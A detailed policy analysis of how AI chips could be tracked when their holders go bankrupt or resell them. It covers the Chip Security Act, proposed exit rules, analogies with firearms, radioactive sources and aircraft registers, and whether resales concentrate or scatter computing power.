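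A US law may soon require some form of tracking for chips abroad. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

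On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the Act in the final defence bill. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland that the Act had changed little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December.

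The most detailed recent version is from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June. It directs the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the department names. Commerce can choose among several kinds of mechanism and can set different requirements for different regions and companies:

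- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-based company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks using trusted servers and secure software;
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The June text of the Act does not require tagging every chip that leaves the country, since an audit or a signed statement could be enough, though Senator Elizabeth Warren summarised the Act that way.

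If the holder failed, some options would work better than others. An auditor might find that the chips are gone, and a dissolved company can't sign statements about its chips. The problem with signed statements may be minor for Commerce, because the text accepts them from US companies only if they keep secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, and the companies most likely to qualify are hyperscalers, which are also the least likely to fail. Smaller neoclouds would probably depend on audits or location checks.

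The Act would apply to used chips abroad when they were exported or transferred, whatever their age. An H100 delivered in 2023 would need a mechanism if its Malaysian holder sold it to a local buyer in 2028. If BIS's broad reading of "in-country transfer" survives, a new tenant might also trigger the requirement. An old chip that stayed with the same holder and user would not be covered.

The June text applies no requirements to chips inside the United States, so a liquidator's sale from Texas to Ohio would still leave no federal record. It also does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or physical changes to the hardware.

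Commerce would have a long time to act. The right-hand column assumes that the Act becomes law at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the June text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule and first required mechanisms | One year | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | End of 2028 |
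| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce decides to require them | Two years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

Even the first mechanisms might therefore arrive after the neocloud failures and mergers that many forecasters expect in 2027. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it decided that they unduly burdened US competitiveness and that its existing powers could not deal with foreign rivals. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

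The June text allows, but does not require, Commerce to record the location and current end user of each covered chip and to verify who owns it. This record is the closest thing to a register in the text. Commerce may also demand information from anyone involved in a chip's sale, distribution or physical security when the chip is going abroad or changing hands there. This power would probably cover a liquidator selling chips to a foreign buyer, and might cover a data-centre landlord. But the record need not include the lender or the ultimate parent, so it could miss a change of control in which the chips and users stayed the same.

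### Criticism of the Act

Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and treaty verification later. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects to the word "periodic" in the passage on inspections. A holder who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. For this reason, nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones.

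The word "periodic" allows Commerce to require surprise visits but does not oblige it to. When an owner leaves the market, the interval between inspections matters as much as surprise. If a failed neocloud sold its chips in eight weeks, the pace of Character.AI's case, it could finish the sale between two quarterly inspections.

Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The 2025 version of the Act gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and the committee's March version extended this to a year. The March version would have made Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Huizenga's June text only allows Commerce to require one. This change could matter a great deal when a chip owner leaves the market, because a failed confirmation may be the first sign that the company has lost control of its chips.

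The industry's main complaint is that the technology is not ready. In early March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed blanket requirements for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers to have the approaches evaluated with NIST, the standards agency, before writing any requirement into law.

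The "on-chip" objection is now much weaker. The original Senate bill defined a mechanism only in general terms, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security feature. The June text explicitly allows audits and signed statements, and doesn't direct Commerce to require new hardware. The industry can still fairly say that nobody has shown how well location checks work across hundreds of data centres with different networks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that only wide deployment could provide proof on a global scale, so demanding that proof first creates a deadlock. It also says that working prototypes already run on H100s.

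Nvidia may have been more confident in private than its trade association was in public. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act and a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could implement the measures (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. His account needs independent support because he wants the Act to pass.

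Country-level tracking of cooperative customers looks feasible. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the tracking technology was readily available, and within three weeks of Foster's interview Nvidia was requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. It is less clear how well tracking would work if the chips' holder were hostile or had stopped operating.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Buyers who didn't enrol used chips would be unable to use them normally, so fewer chips would become untracked after a sale. But if a lender repossessed 6,000 chips, nobody might be able to run them until the government approved the next holder, and they would lose value every month the lender waited.

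## Rules that could apply when a holder leaves

A chip register stays accurate only if someone reports each sale, and a company that is closing has little reason to do so. A government could require a departing holder to report, or to take further steps, before giving up its chips. The table lists eight possible rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
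| Notice to an authority | A planned sale or closure | The seller | Waiting time | The company closes without telling anyone |
| Final inventory and handover of records | Bankruptcy or closure | The company or its trustee | Staff time | The staff have left and the records are wrong |
| Sale only to vetted buyers | Any sale above a set size | The seller | Fewer bidders | A vetted buyer resells to someone else |
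| Liability for the last recorded holder | A chip turns up somewhere unlawful | The holder named in the register | Checks and insurance | That holder no longer exists |
| Return to the maker or lessor | End of use, or default | The holder, then the maker or lessor | The buyback price | The maker offers too little |
| State right of first purchase | A signed sale at a known price | The government | The full price of the chips | No budget, or a missed deadline |
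| Money set aside for custody | The original purchase | The first owner | A deposit or guarantee | The sum is too small |
| Certified destruction | Chips break or nobody wants them | The holder and an inspector | Lost resale value | Someone certifies chips that were really sold |

Researchers have proposed versions of most of these rules for AI chips. The exceptions are the final inventory at closure, the state right of first purchase and the custody money, which come from other fields.

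### Proposals for AI chips

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities. Member states would have to give the coalition's technical body at least 14 days' notice of any domestic or international chip transfer and wait for its approval. The body would normally approve transfers between members and refuse transfers to non-members. These duties fall on governments, so each would need its own law to make a liquidator wait for approval. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

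Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. This would make it harder for a company to explain missing chips by claiming that they broke, but a trustee would have to store broken servers until an inspector came.

Under the treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. A liquidator could split 5,000 H100s into 313 lots of 16 or fewer, and each buyer could keep its lot at an unmonitored site. The treaty forbids states from breaking up clusters to avoid monitoring, but a liquidator might sell in small lots simply because small buyers pay more. The technical body would have to catch this when it reviewed the transfers.

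Milder proposals would require only reporting. Scher and Thiergart think a register that owners update at every sale could be ready within a year. In June 2025, researchers urged BIS to require notification of advanced chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). Under that requirement, a liquidator would have to report a sale to a buyer in Malaysia but not a sale within the United States.

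The research group Convergence Analysis examined how the United States might enforce a reporting rule. It expected little trouble with new chips, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. Sales between two foreign companies would be harder, because the US government had no precedent for making foreign companies report such sales and would have to threaten to cut those companies off from American technology. In a liquidation, the threat would have to work on the buyer, because the seller is closing. The November 2026 rule now provides a partial precedent for foreign reporting, since foreign sellers in five countries must report certain sales to American buyers.

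Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, supports last-holder liability, which makes the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible if a chip is diverted. This gives every company a reason to check its buyer. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* applies this principle only to silicon wafers and unfinished chips. Once a finished chip reaches its final owner, it relies on a directory of owners, and inspectors investigate if an owner loses a large number of chips.

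Making the last holder liable works least well when that holder is bankrupt. In a US liquidation, fines for a company's earlier violations are generally paid only after its ordinary unsecured creditors, so the government would usually collect nothing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests penalties for unauthorised resale and restrictions on offenders' access to software updates, cloud services and even electricity. These would put pressure on the next holder rather than on the failed company.

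A government could make the lender liable instead, since the lender has money and often a list of the chips. In 1990, a US appeals court suggested that a lender able to influence a borrower's handling of hazardous waste might have to pay for the clean-up. Congress narrowed that liability in 1996 and protected lenders that repossess a site and promptly try to sell it. A chip law could similarly protect a lender that reports the chips it repossesses and identifies their buyer.

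Export rules already require sellers to vet some foreign buyers. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that BIS can also impose a licence requirement by telling a company that particular items pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to a restricted data centre. BIS could therefore write to the trustee of a failed neocloud to require a licence before a risky foreign sale, but only if it knew the sale was coming, which a notice rule would help ensure.

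*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains the closest proposal to a return rule. Under that proposal, authorities would conduct a census of existing chips, starting with the makers' records, and recall some of them to add hardware that enforces limits on their use. A maker could add this hardware when an owner leaves the market, because the chips would be idle anyway. But the maker also sells new chips, so it might buy old ones mainly to keep them off the market. A government would have to decide who sets the price and whether the maker must resell the chips it modifies.

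### Gun dealers that close

US gun dealers must record every firearm they buy and sell, including its serial number. Under the Gun Control Act, a dealer that closes for good has 30 days to send these records to the federal government. If another licensed dealer takes over the business, the records can go to that dealer instead. Federal regulations also let a bankruptcy trustee keep running the business under the existing licence, if the trustee submits it for endorsement within 30 days.

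The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) keeps the closed dealers' records in West Virginia and uses them to trace guns that police recover. A trace runs from the maker through the wholesaler and the dealer to the first retail buyer. Without these records, a trace would stop at any dealer that had closed. A trace of an AI server would likewise stop at a buyer that had gone into liquidation.

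ATF's system has limits that a chip rule might share. A trace usually ends with the first retail buyer, because many private resales leave no record. Congress has also barred ATF from building a national gun registry, and the Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that staff could not run text searches on the stored images of closed dealers' records. Chip records could be searchable from the start, but only if lawmakers accepted a central record of who owns which chips.

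The bigger difference is that gun dealers must renew a licence every three years, so ATF can notice when a dealer disappears. Owning H100s in Texas requires no licence, so an authority might not know that a small neocloud had existed, let alone that it had failed to send in its records.

### Abandoned radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories use sealed radioactive sources for radiotherapy, sterilisation and measurement. A disaster in Goiânia, Brazil, began when an owner left one behind. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1988 report, a private radiotherapy institute moved and left a machine containing caesium-137 in its old building. It did not tell the authorities, although its licence required it to. In September 1987 two people took the source from the building, by then derelict, and broke it open. The radiation killed four people, and officials found contamination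 on or in 249 people.

The institute had ignored a notice rule, so a stronger version of the same rule might not have helped. EU law now also has a financial requirement. Under Directive 2013/59/Euratom, a government may license a high-activity radioactive source only after the holder has arranged for its management after use, which can include returning it to its supplier. The holder must back these arrangements with a financial guarantee, or something equivalent, that covers the holder's insolvency.

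In the United States, companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must notify it in writing immediately after a bankruptcy filing. They must also report transfers of the most dangerous radioactive sources, with serial numbers, by the end of the next business day, and check their inventory against the national record every year. The financial requirements are weaker. Under the long-standing formula, a holder of sealed caesium-137 needs a financial guarantee only above 100,000 curies, while the Goiânia source contained about 1,400.

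The owner of a disused radioactive source has to pay someone to take it, but most AI chips can be sold, so their owner or lender will usually look after them. A custody fund would matter mainly for old chips that nobody wants. If six months of guarded storage and an inventory cost $60 a chip, the owner of a new $30,000 chip would have to set aside 0.2% of its price. This would be cheap, but a fund that paid only for storage would not settle who should get the chips afterwards.

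### Aircraft and their creditors

Aircraft resemble AI chips most closely in how companies pay for them. Airlines often lease their planes or borrow against them, and a plane can be worth a lot even to a lender that doesn't know how to operate one. The US aviation regulator keeps a public register that lists each aircraft's serial number and registered owner.

The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol created an international register of creditors' claims. Anyone can search it by maker, model and serial number for a small fee. A claim generally has priority over those registered later. The register lists engines separately from airframes because airlines move engines between planes. AI companies move chips between servers, so a chip register would need to list chips separately from servers.

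The protocol also has insolvency rules. Countries can adopt a version under which the airline's administrator must either correct the defaults and promise to keep paying within a fixed period, or hand over the aircraft. The similar US rule gives 60 days. Until the handover, the protocol requires the administrator to maintain the aircraft and preserve its value.

Article 51 of the convention allows governments to add protocols for other kinds of "high-value mobile equipment" if each item can be uniquely identified. AI chips have serial numbers, so they seem to qualify. A chip protocol would give lenders a reason to register their claims and keep them up to date, an incentive that most other chip registers lack. The resulting register would not show where the chips were or who used them.

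Knowing who owns something also doesn't guarantee that the owner can get it back. Russia had joined the convention, but in 2022, after Western sanctions, it let its airlines re-register hundreds of foreign-owned planes at home. The lessors knew exactly which aircraft they had lost. Public registers can also be wrong about owners. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the US aircraft register relied largely on what applicants declared, which let some owners hide their identities behind companies and trusts.

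| | Number | Value of one | Mobility | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in the US | Hundreds of millions | Usually hundreds of dollars | One person can carry it | One can kill |
| High-activity radioactive sources in the US | Tens of thousands | Often negative after use | Small, but heavily shielded | One can kill |
| Aircraft on the US register | Roughly 300,000 | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Can fly abroad, but needs airports | One can kill |
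| AI accelerators | Millions worldwide | About $60 for a V100 to $75,000 for a B300 | Eight fit in a server on a pallet | One is harmless; the concern is large groups |

AI chips are few enough and valuable enough to track in a register, at least while they are fairly new. Strict rules are harder to justify for chips than for guns or caesium, because losing one chip does almost no harm. A chip rule could therefore allow small losses, as long as it detected the loss of hundreds or thousands.

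### Would bankruptcy law allow these rules?

A trustee has to get as much money as possible for the creditors, reasonably quickly. If a law limits who may buy AI chips, the trustee has to find the best price among the permitted buyers.

Under US bankruptcy law, if a company promised customers that it would not sell their personal data, a trustee who wants to sell it anyway generally needs an independent ombudsman's review and a judge's approval. Congress could add a similar check for large lots of AI chips. The ombudsman would tell the judge who the buyer was and where the chips were going, and the judge could decide at the sale hearing, which is already required.

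Because the automatic stay does not stop regulators from enforcing their rules, an authority could sue a bankrupt neocloud to make it produce a list of its chips. Courts decide whether this "police power" exception applies by looking at whether the government is protecting the public or mainly its own finances. An order to hand over records would probably pass this test. The stay would still block the authority from collecting custody costs, because the exception does not cover enforcing a money judgment.

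*Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985) shows the same problem. Ohio had ordered a man to clean up a hazardous waste site, and a receiver then took over his assets. The Supreme Court held that by then the state was only seeking money from him, so his bankruptcy could cancel the obligation. An authority that waits until a neocloud fails before asking for custody money could become another creditor. A bank guarantee arranged at purchase would avoid this, since the bank pays the authority directly.

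A rule that applied only to bankrupt companies would be easier to challenge. The Bankruptcy Code generally lets a trustee sell property despite contracts or laws that would take it away because of the owner's insolvency. Nvidia could therefore have trouble enforcing a contract that let it buy back chips whenever a customer went bankrupt. A state right of first purchase is open to the same challenge unless it applies to every large sale or Congress writes an exception.

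The French state has a right of first purchase that applies even when the seller is solvent. After an important artwork is sold at auction, the state has 15 days to take the winning bidder's place at the same price. A similar rule for chips would not reduce what creditors receive, though bidders might stay away if they expected to lose what they had won. The government would also need enough cash at short notice and a reason to own old H100s. The draft treaty's notes suggest that the US government could take private chips for public purposes if it paid fair compensation, which would cost about as much.

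Abandonment is the hardest case. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), a bankrupt waste-oil company had left more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil at a site in New York. The trustee abandoned the site after failing to find a buyer, and New York paid about $2.5 million to make it safe. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

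The Court called this exception narrow and tied it to "imminent and identifiable harm". Leaking oil clearly poses such harm, but a rack of switched-off H100s probably does not, because any harm depends on who buys the chips and how they use them. A trustee could therefore argue that a chip rule does not limit the power to abandon. Congress could settle the matter by requiring trustees to notify an authority and list the serial numbers before they abandon AI chips. This would cost creditors far less than a duty to keep the chips.

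### Following 5,000 H100s

A hypothetical neocloud in Texas has 5,000 H100s in 625 servers. The chips are worth $100 million at $20,000 each, and a lender has a claim on all of them. The managers sell five servers without telling the lender, and the neocloud then files for bankruptcy. A cloud company buys 400 servers along with the lease on the hall. A broker buys 150 and resells them within a month. The trustee abandons the remaining 70, which need repairs, and the landlord sells them for cash.

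Suppose an official tries to find a company's AI chips a year after it filed for bankruptcy. Special rules could have required the company to notify an authority when it filed, the trustee to list every serial number within 30 days, and anyone who received chips from the estate to sign for them. Without such rules, the official might have none of these records.

| Chips | Where they went | Without the rule | With the rule |
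|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | Cloud company, same hall | Court papers name the buyer | Same, plus serial numbers |
| 1,200 | Broker, then unknown buyers | Court papers name the broker and "150 servers" | Serial numbers lead to the broker |
| 560 | Landlord, then a cash buyer | No record of the sale | Serial numbers lead to the landlord |
| 40 | Secret sale before the filing | Perhaps nobody notices | The inventory shows a gap |

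Without the rule, the official can find 3,200 chips but loses track of the other 1,800. Those 1,800 chips have a combined TPP of about 28 million, more than twice the threshold in the November export rule.

With the rule, the official knows who received 4,960 of the chips, and the trustee has 40 serial numbers to ask the managers about. But the official still does not know where the broker's 1,200 chips are. The rule binds the departing neocloud and the people who deal with its estate, so the record extends only one sale further than it would without the rule. For the official to follow the chips further, the broker would have to report its own sales too.

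The inventory is cheap even if the power is already off and a technician has to open every server. At 20 minutes each, 625 servers would take about 208 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost around $21,000, or about 0.02% of what the chips are worth.

### Objections to exit rules

Delay is the most expensive problem. Leaving 5,000 H100s idle for 14 days would lose about $2 million in earnings, or 2% of the chips' value, assuming October's transaction rent of $2.74 an hour per chip, 70% utilisation and running costs of 70 cents an hour per chip. The loss could be larger if prices were falling. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has warned that computing capacity could exceed businesses' needs in 2027, according to Hindustan Times.

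Notice does not have to delay a sale. If the company notifies the authority when it files for bankruptcy, the 14-day notice period will pass while the trustee is still looking for bidders. Customers can keep using the chips in the meantime. Requiring approval is riskier because an understaffed authority might take months to decide. A law could treat silence as consent after 14 days, but the authority would then miss some sales it should have stopped.

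Lenders could charge more interest if they expected to recover less after a default. At the 4.8% yearly default rate that Kulp reported, they would need about 0.1 percentage points of extra interest to offset a notice rule that reduced their recovery by 2% of the loan (4.8% × 2%). At the 21.9% rate implied by CoreWeave's late-November swap price, they would need about 0.4 points. A vetted-buyer rule that reduced recovery by 20% of the loan would add about one point at the lower default rate and more than four at the higher one, which could be too much for a company already paying 11%.

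Part of that loss might not deserve protection. If the highest bidder plans to smuggle the chips, a lender that must refuse the bid loses money it could not lawfully have expected. The lender's legitimate loss comes from losing honest bidders who lack the paperwork or will not wait.

Lenders also have reasons to want a good inventory. In the example, the managers sold 40 of the lender's chips, worth about $800,000, and only the count revealed it. Aircraft lenders supported the Cape Town system because it protects their claims, and export-credit agencies may reduce their fees by up to 10% for airlines in countries that apply it properly. Most of this benefit probably comes from faster repossession rather than the register. To win lenders' support for a chip inventory, a government could offer them a similar deadline for getting their chips back.

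Privacy is a more serious objection to a public register than to a confidential one. A list of chips and sites could help thieves or foreign spies, and reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting tracking to certain chips or large volumes, where individuals have less at stake. The US aircraft register has become less open because private owners can now ask the regulator to hide their details. A chip register could show the public only that a lender has a claim on the chip with a given serial number, while letting officials see the holder and the address. Foreign governments could still object if the officials were American, as Convergence Analysis warns.

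Small holders would find the paperwork hardest. A university with three old servers should not need a lawyer to sell them, and exempting sellers below a threshold would spare it that. The threshold should depend on how many chips the seller has held over a period such as the past year, rather than on the size of each sale. Otherwise the neocloud in the example could sell its 625 servers one at a time and never file a notice.

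## Whether exits concentrate or scatter computing power

An authority would have one fewer holder to oversee if all 625 of the bankrupt Texas neocloud's servers went to one existing cloud company, and 624 more if each went to a different new holder. One bankruptcy can also concentrate and scatter computing power at the same time. If a hyperscaler takes 400 of the servers and a broker sells the rest one or two at a time, the largest companies' share of computing power goes up, and so does the number of holders.

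Several conditions influence which way the chips go:

| | Favours a few large buyers | Favours many small buyers |
|---|---|---|
| What is for sale | The building, its power and the chips together | Only the hardware |
| Type of hardware | Liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips | Air-cooled servers of eight chips, or single cards |
| Age | New enough to deserve scarce power | Old enough for the owner to want the power back |
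| Time | The seller needs one quick deal | A broker can spend months splitting the lot |
| Export rules | A foreign sale where only US-based buyers escape a licence | A sale inside the United States |

### Where newer and older chips go

Ownership of AI chips was becoming more concentrated even before the credit squeeze. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Few large holders had failed by then, so most of the increase probably came from purchases of new chips. Neocloud failures could concentrate ownership further. If the five companies bought a quarter of the chips that everyone else owns, their share would rise to about 78%.

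Forecasters expect many neoclouds to merge or find a buyer, but the buyer does not have to be a hyperscaler. When two neoclouds merge, fewer companies hold chips, but the hyperscalers' share stays the same. Power and cooling requirements limit who can buy the newest racks, so the most likely buyers are companies that already run such racks or can take over the building that houses them.

Older chips tend to move in the opposite direction, from hyperscalers to smaller holders. The 9,600 A100s on eBay came from a hyperscaler. Epoch AI counts an A100 as about 0.32 of an H100, so the lot equals about 3,000 H100s, and it would draw around eight megawatts. On 28 October Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 764,000 H100-equivalents and 618 megawatts. Abilene gets more than three times as much computing power from each megawatt, which gives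 hyperscalers short of power a reason to let older chips go.

Small buyers can find these chips in several places. In May 2026, a dealer in Berlin advertised three eight-chip A100 servers to buyers in Germany and abroad (resale.info, *Servers NVIDIA DGX A100 320GB*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that Compute Exchange, which started as a marketplace for computing time from more than 100 providers, had added one for hardware. Such marketplaces make it cheaper to split up a large lot, though their operators may also have records that an authority could request.

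If hyperscalers owned every A100 sold from 2022 onwards and resold them all, their share of the world's computing power would fall by only about 1.4 percentage points. This assumes about 896,000 chips, enough to fill 112,000 eight-chip servers, based on Epoch AI's central estimates of quarterly sales. Including A100s sold in 2020 and 2021 would make the drop somewhat larger. But the resales could create tens of thousands of new holders. Over the next few years, the largest companies will most likely own a growing share of computing power while the number of holders also grows.

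The surplus in Asia may not change who holds the chips. If operators there find American tenants to replace Tencent and other Chinese customers, the chips will stay in the same racks under the same owners. If they can't, they may have to sell the hardware, and some of it could go to small buyers. The Business Times reports that Ronit Jain of Liquid Compute would not name any sellers or buyers, so it is hard to tell how much capacity is changing hands.

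### What 9,600 old chips could do

The eBay lot gives an idea of what a large surplus could do if one buyer kept it together. Chips never reach their top speed in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. If they average 35% of the A100's 312 trillion operations per second, the lot performs:

9,600 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.35 ≈ 1.05 × 10^18 operations per second

At that rate, the lot would take about 110 days to reach 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would take about three years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Training GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which the lot could perform in about 230 days.

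The calculation assumes a fast network. Clubic's *NVIDIA : un supercalculateur géant avec 9 600 GPU A100* reports that each eight-chip server has one 200-gigabit-per-second network card per chip, so the original owner probably built the system for the chips to work together. A buyer would still need the switches and cables that connect the servers, and press accounts do not make clear how many came with the lot. With a poor network, the chips would spend more time waiting. If that held them to 15% of top speed, 10^25 operations would take more than eight months.

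The buyer would also face frequent breakdowns. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that Meta had one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. At the same rate, 9,600 chips would have four or five failures a day, or about 500 in 110 days. Training software can save its progress and restart, so a failure need not ruin the run, but someone has to replace the broken parts.

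Three years is too long for a sensible training run anyway. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. The faster these grow, the sooner a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money overtakes a long run. At current rates, the limit T is about four and a half months, which is long enough for a 110-day run but not a three-year one. Rahman estimates that T would rise to about two years if governments tightly restricted AI development. Even then, the lot would reach only about 6.7 × 10^25 operations.

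Old chips compare even less favourably with current sites. Abilene has about 250 times the lot's computing power and, at the same 35% utilisation, could perform 10^25 operations in about 11 hours. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The lot would have had nearly 4% of the largest site's computing power then, but it has only 0.4% of Abilene's now.

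### The shrinking share of older chips

The world total is growing almost as fast. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and, in a separate analysis, that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table adds up Epoch's sales estimates for Nvidia's two older generations. Its figures for 2026 and 2027 assume that the world total keeps growing at the same rate and that Nvidia sells few more of these older chips.

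| Chips | Sold 2022–2025, in H100-equivalents | Share, end of 2025 | Share, end of 2026 | Share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.28 million | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 22% | 7% | 2% |

The best argument against worrying about dispersal is that H100s may make up a few per cent of the world's computing power by the time most of them reach the used market. A government that oversaw only new chips would then cover nearly all the rest.

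But a small share can still be a large number of chips. If authorities lost track of 5% of the H100s and H200s, 215,000 chips would be missing, with about 70 times the computing power of the eBay lot. The missing chips would probably be in many places, so the danger depends on what people can do with scattered chips.

### The case against dispersal

Peter Barnett and Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California have each written about this problem. The institute favours an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

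In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could stop governments from restraining AI development if they later decided to. The plan he considers follows the draft treaty on superintelligence, which would ban training runs above a set size and keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. Gathering the chips is feasible today because most computing power is in relatively few large sites. Each sale to a small holder makes gathering them harder, since officials would have to find the holder and persuade or force it to give up its chips.

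Barnett thinks that wide dispersal might be impossible to reverse in practice, and that nobody knows how much would be too much. He therefore wants governments to act early by limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies instead. He is writing about chip sales in general, but an exit that splits up a cluster also disperses chips. A rule that let a liquidator sell only to vetted buyers would serve his purpose if most of those buyers were large.

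Barnett's argument is strongest for people who want to keep the option of a strict international halt. He accepts that such close monitoring matters less to governments that would settle for lower safety, for example by relying on legal liability or company reports. Such a government might reasonably let small buyers have old chips and ask only for a record of the sale.

Scattered chips would matter more if people could use them to train one model. Training normally requires very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange results. In distributed training, groups of chips in different places work separately and exchange compressed updates only occasionally, so slower connections are enough. Rahman modelled this approach and concluded that a determined developer could exceed existing legal thresholds without putting the chips in one large data centre. But the method wastes much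 of the hardware's capacity, and he considers it too expensive to be attractive today.

These results rely on a long extrapolation. The largest published training run using the methods that Rahman models took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty at the upper end. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data. The general conclusion that large data centres are no longer strictly necessary seems safer than any particular cost estimate.

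Rahman's most important point for used chips is that recent methods can combine different kinds of hardware in one training run. A developer could therefore add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones and exceed a legal limit without the regulator noticing. This weakens any register that covers only new chips for as long as the old ones stay useful. Many of the old chips cannot get built-in location checks later because their basic software does not support them.

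A register that covered most existing chips would be much more effective. Distributed training needs extra hardware because it is less efficient, so a developer would have to obtain even more unregistered chips. Rahman also recommends surprise inspections, scrutiny of large purchases and rewards for whistleblowers. A developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report it.

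### Running models that already exist

Old chips matter more for running finished models than for training new ones. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. Each rack in the eBay lot had 32 A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.28 terabytes in total. One rack could therefore hold one such model, and the whole lot could run about 300 copies.

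Those copies would be slow and use a lot of electricity. A100s also lack hardware support for some of the compact number formats that newer models use. But if 300 buyers took one rack each, every buyer could still run a model. Splitting up the lot would destroy most of its value for training but very little of its value for running models.

How dangerous scattered chips are depends on which models people can get. Barnett would let people keep running today's models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. If a developer published a far more dangerous model, or someone stole one, the authorities would have to monitor even small groups of chips. Barnett expects that to be so difficult that he would rather stop anyone from training such a model. He also cites estimates that, as algorithms improve, the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to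 60 each year. Old chips can therefore run and train more capable models over time, even as they fall further behind the frontier.

### Access and the risks of concentration

Researchers still rely heavily on old chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), published by an investment firm, counted 15,327 mentions of the older A100 in research papers, against 9,823 for the H100 and H200 and 902 for the Blackwell generation. The count does not distinguish owned chips from rented ones, so it does not show how many researchers would be worse off if they could not buy used servers.

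Renting, Barnett's alternative, suits some buyers better than others. Suppose a university can buy an eight-chip A100 server for $50,000, roughly the eBay asking price, and run it for 50 cents an hour per chip. If it used the chips constantly, running the server would cost about $35,000 a year, while renting the same chips at the December 2025 rate of $1.35 an hour would cost about $95,000. Buying would save nearly $60,000 a year, so the server would pay for itself in about ten months. If the university needed the chips only a quarter of the time, renting would cost about $24,000 a year, less than the $35,000 to keep its own server running. A ban on small sales would therefore hurt heavy users most.

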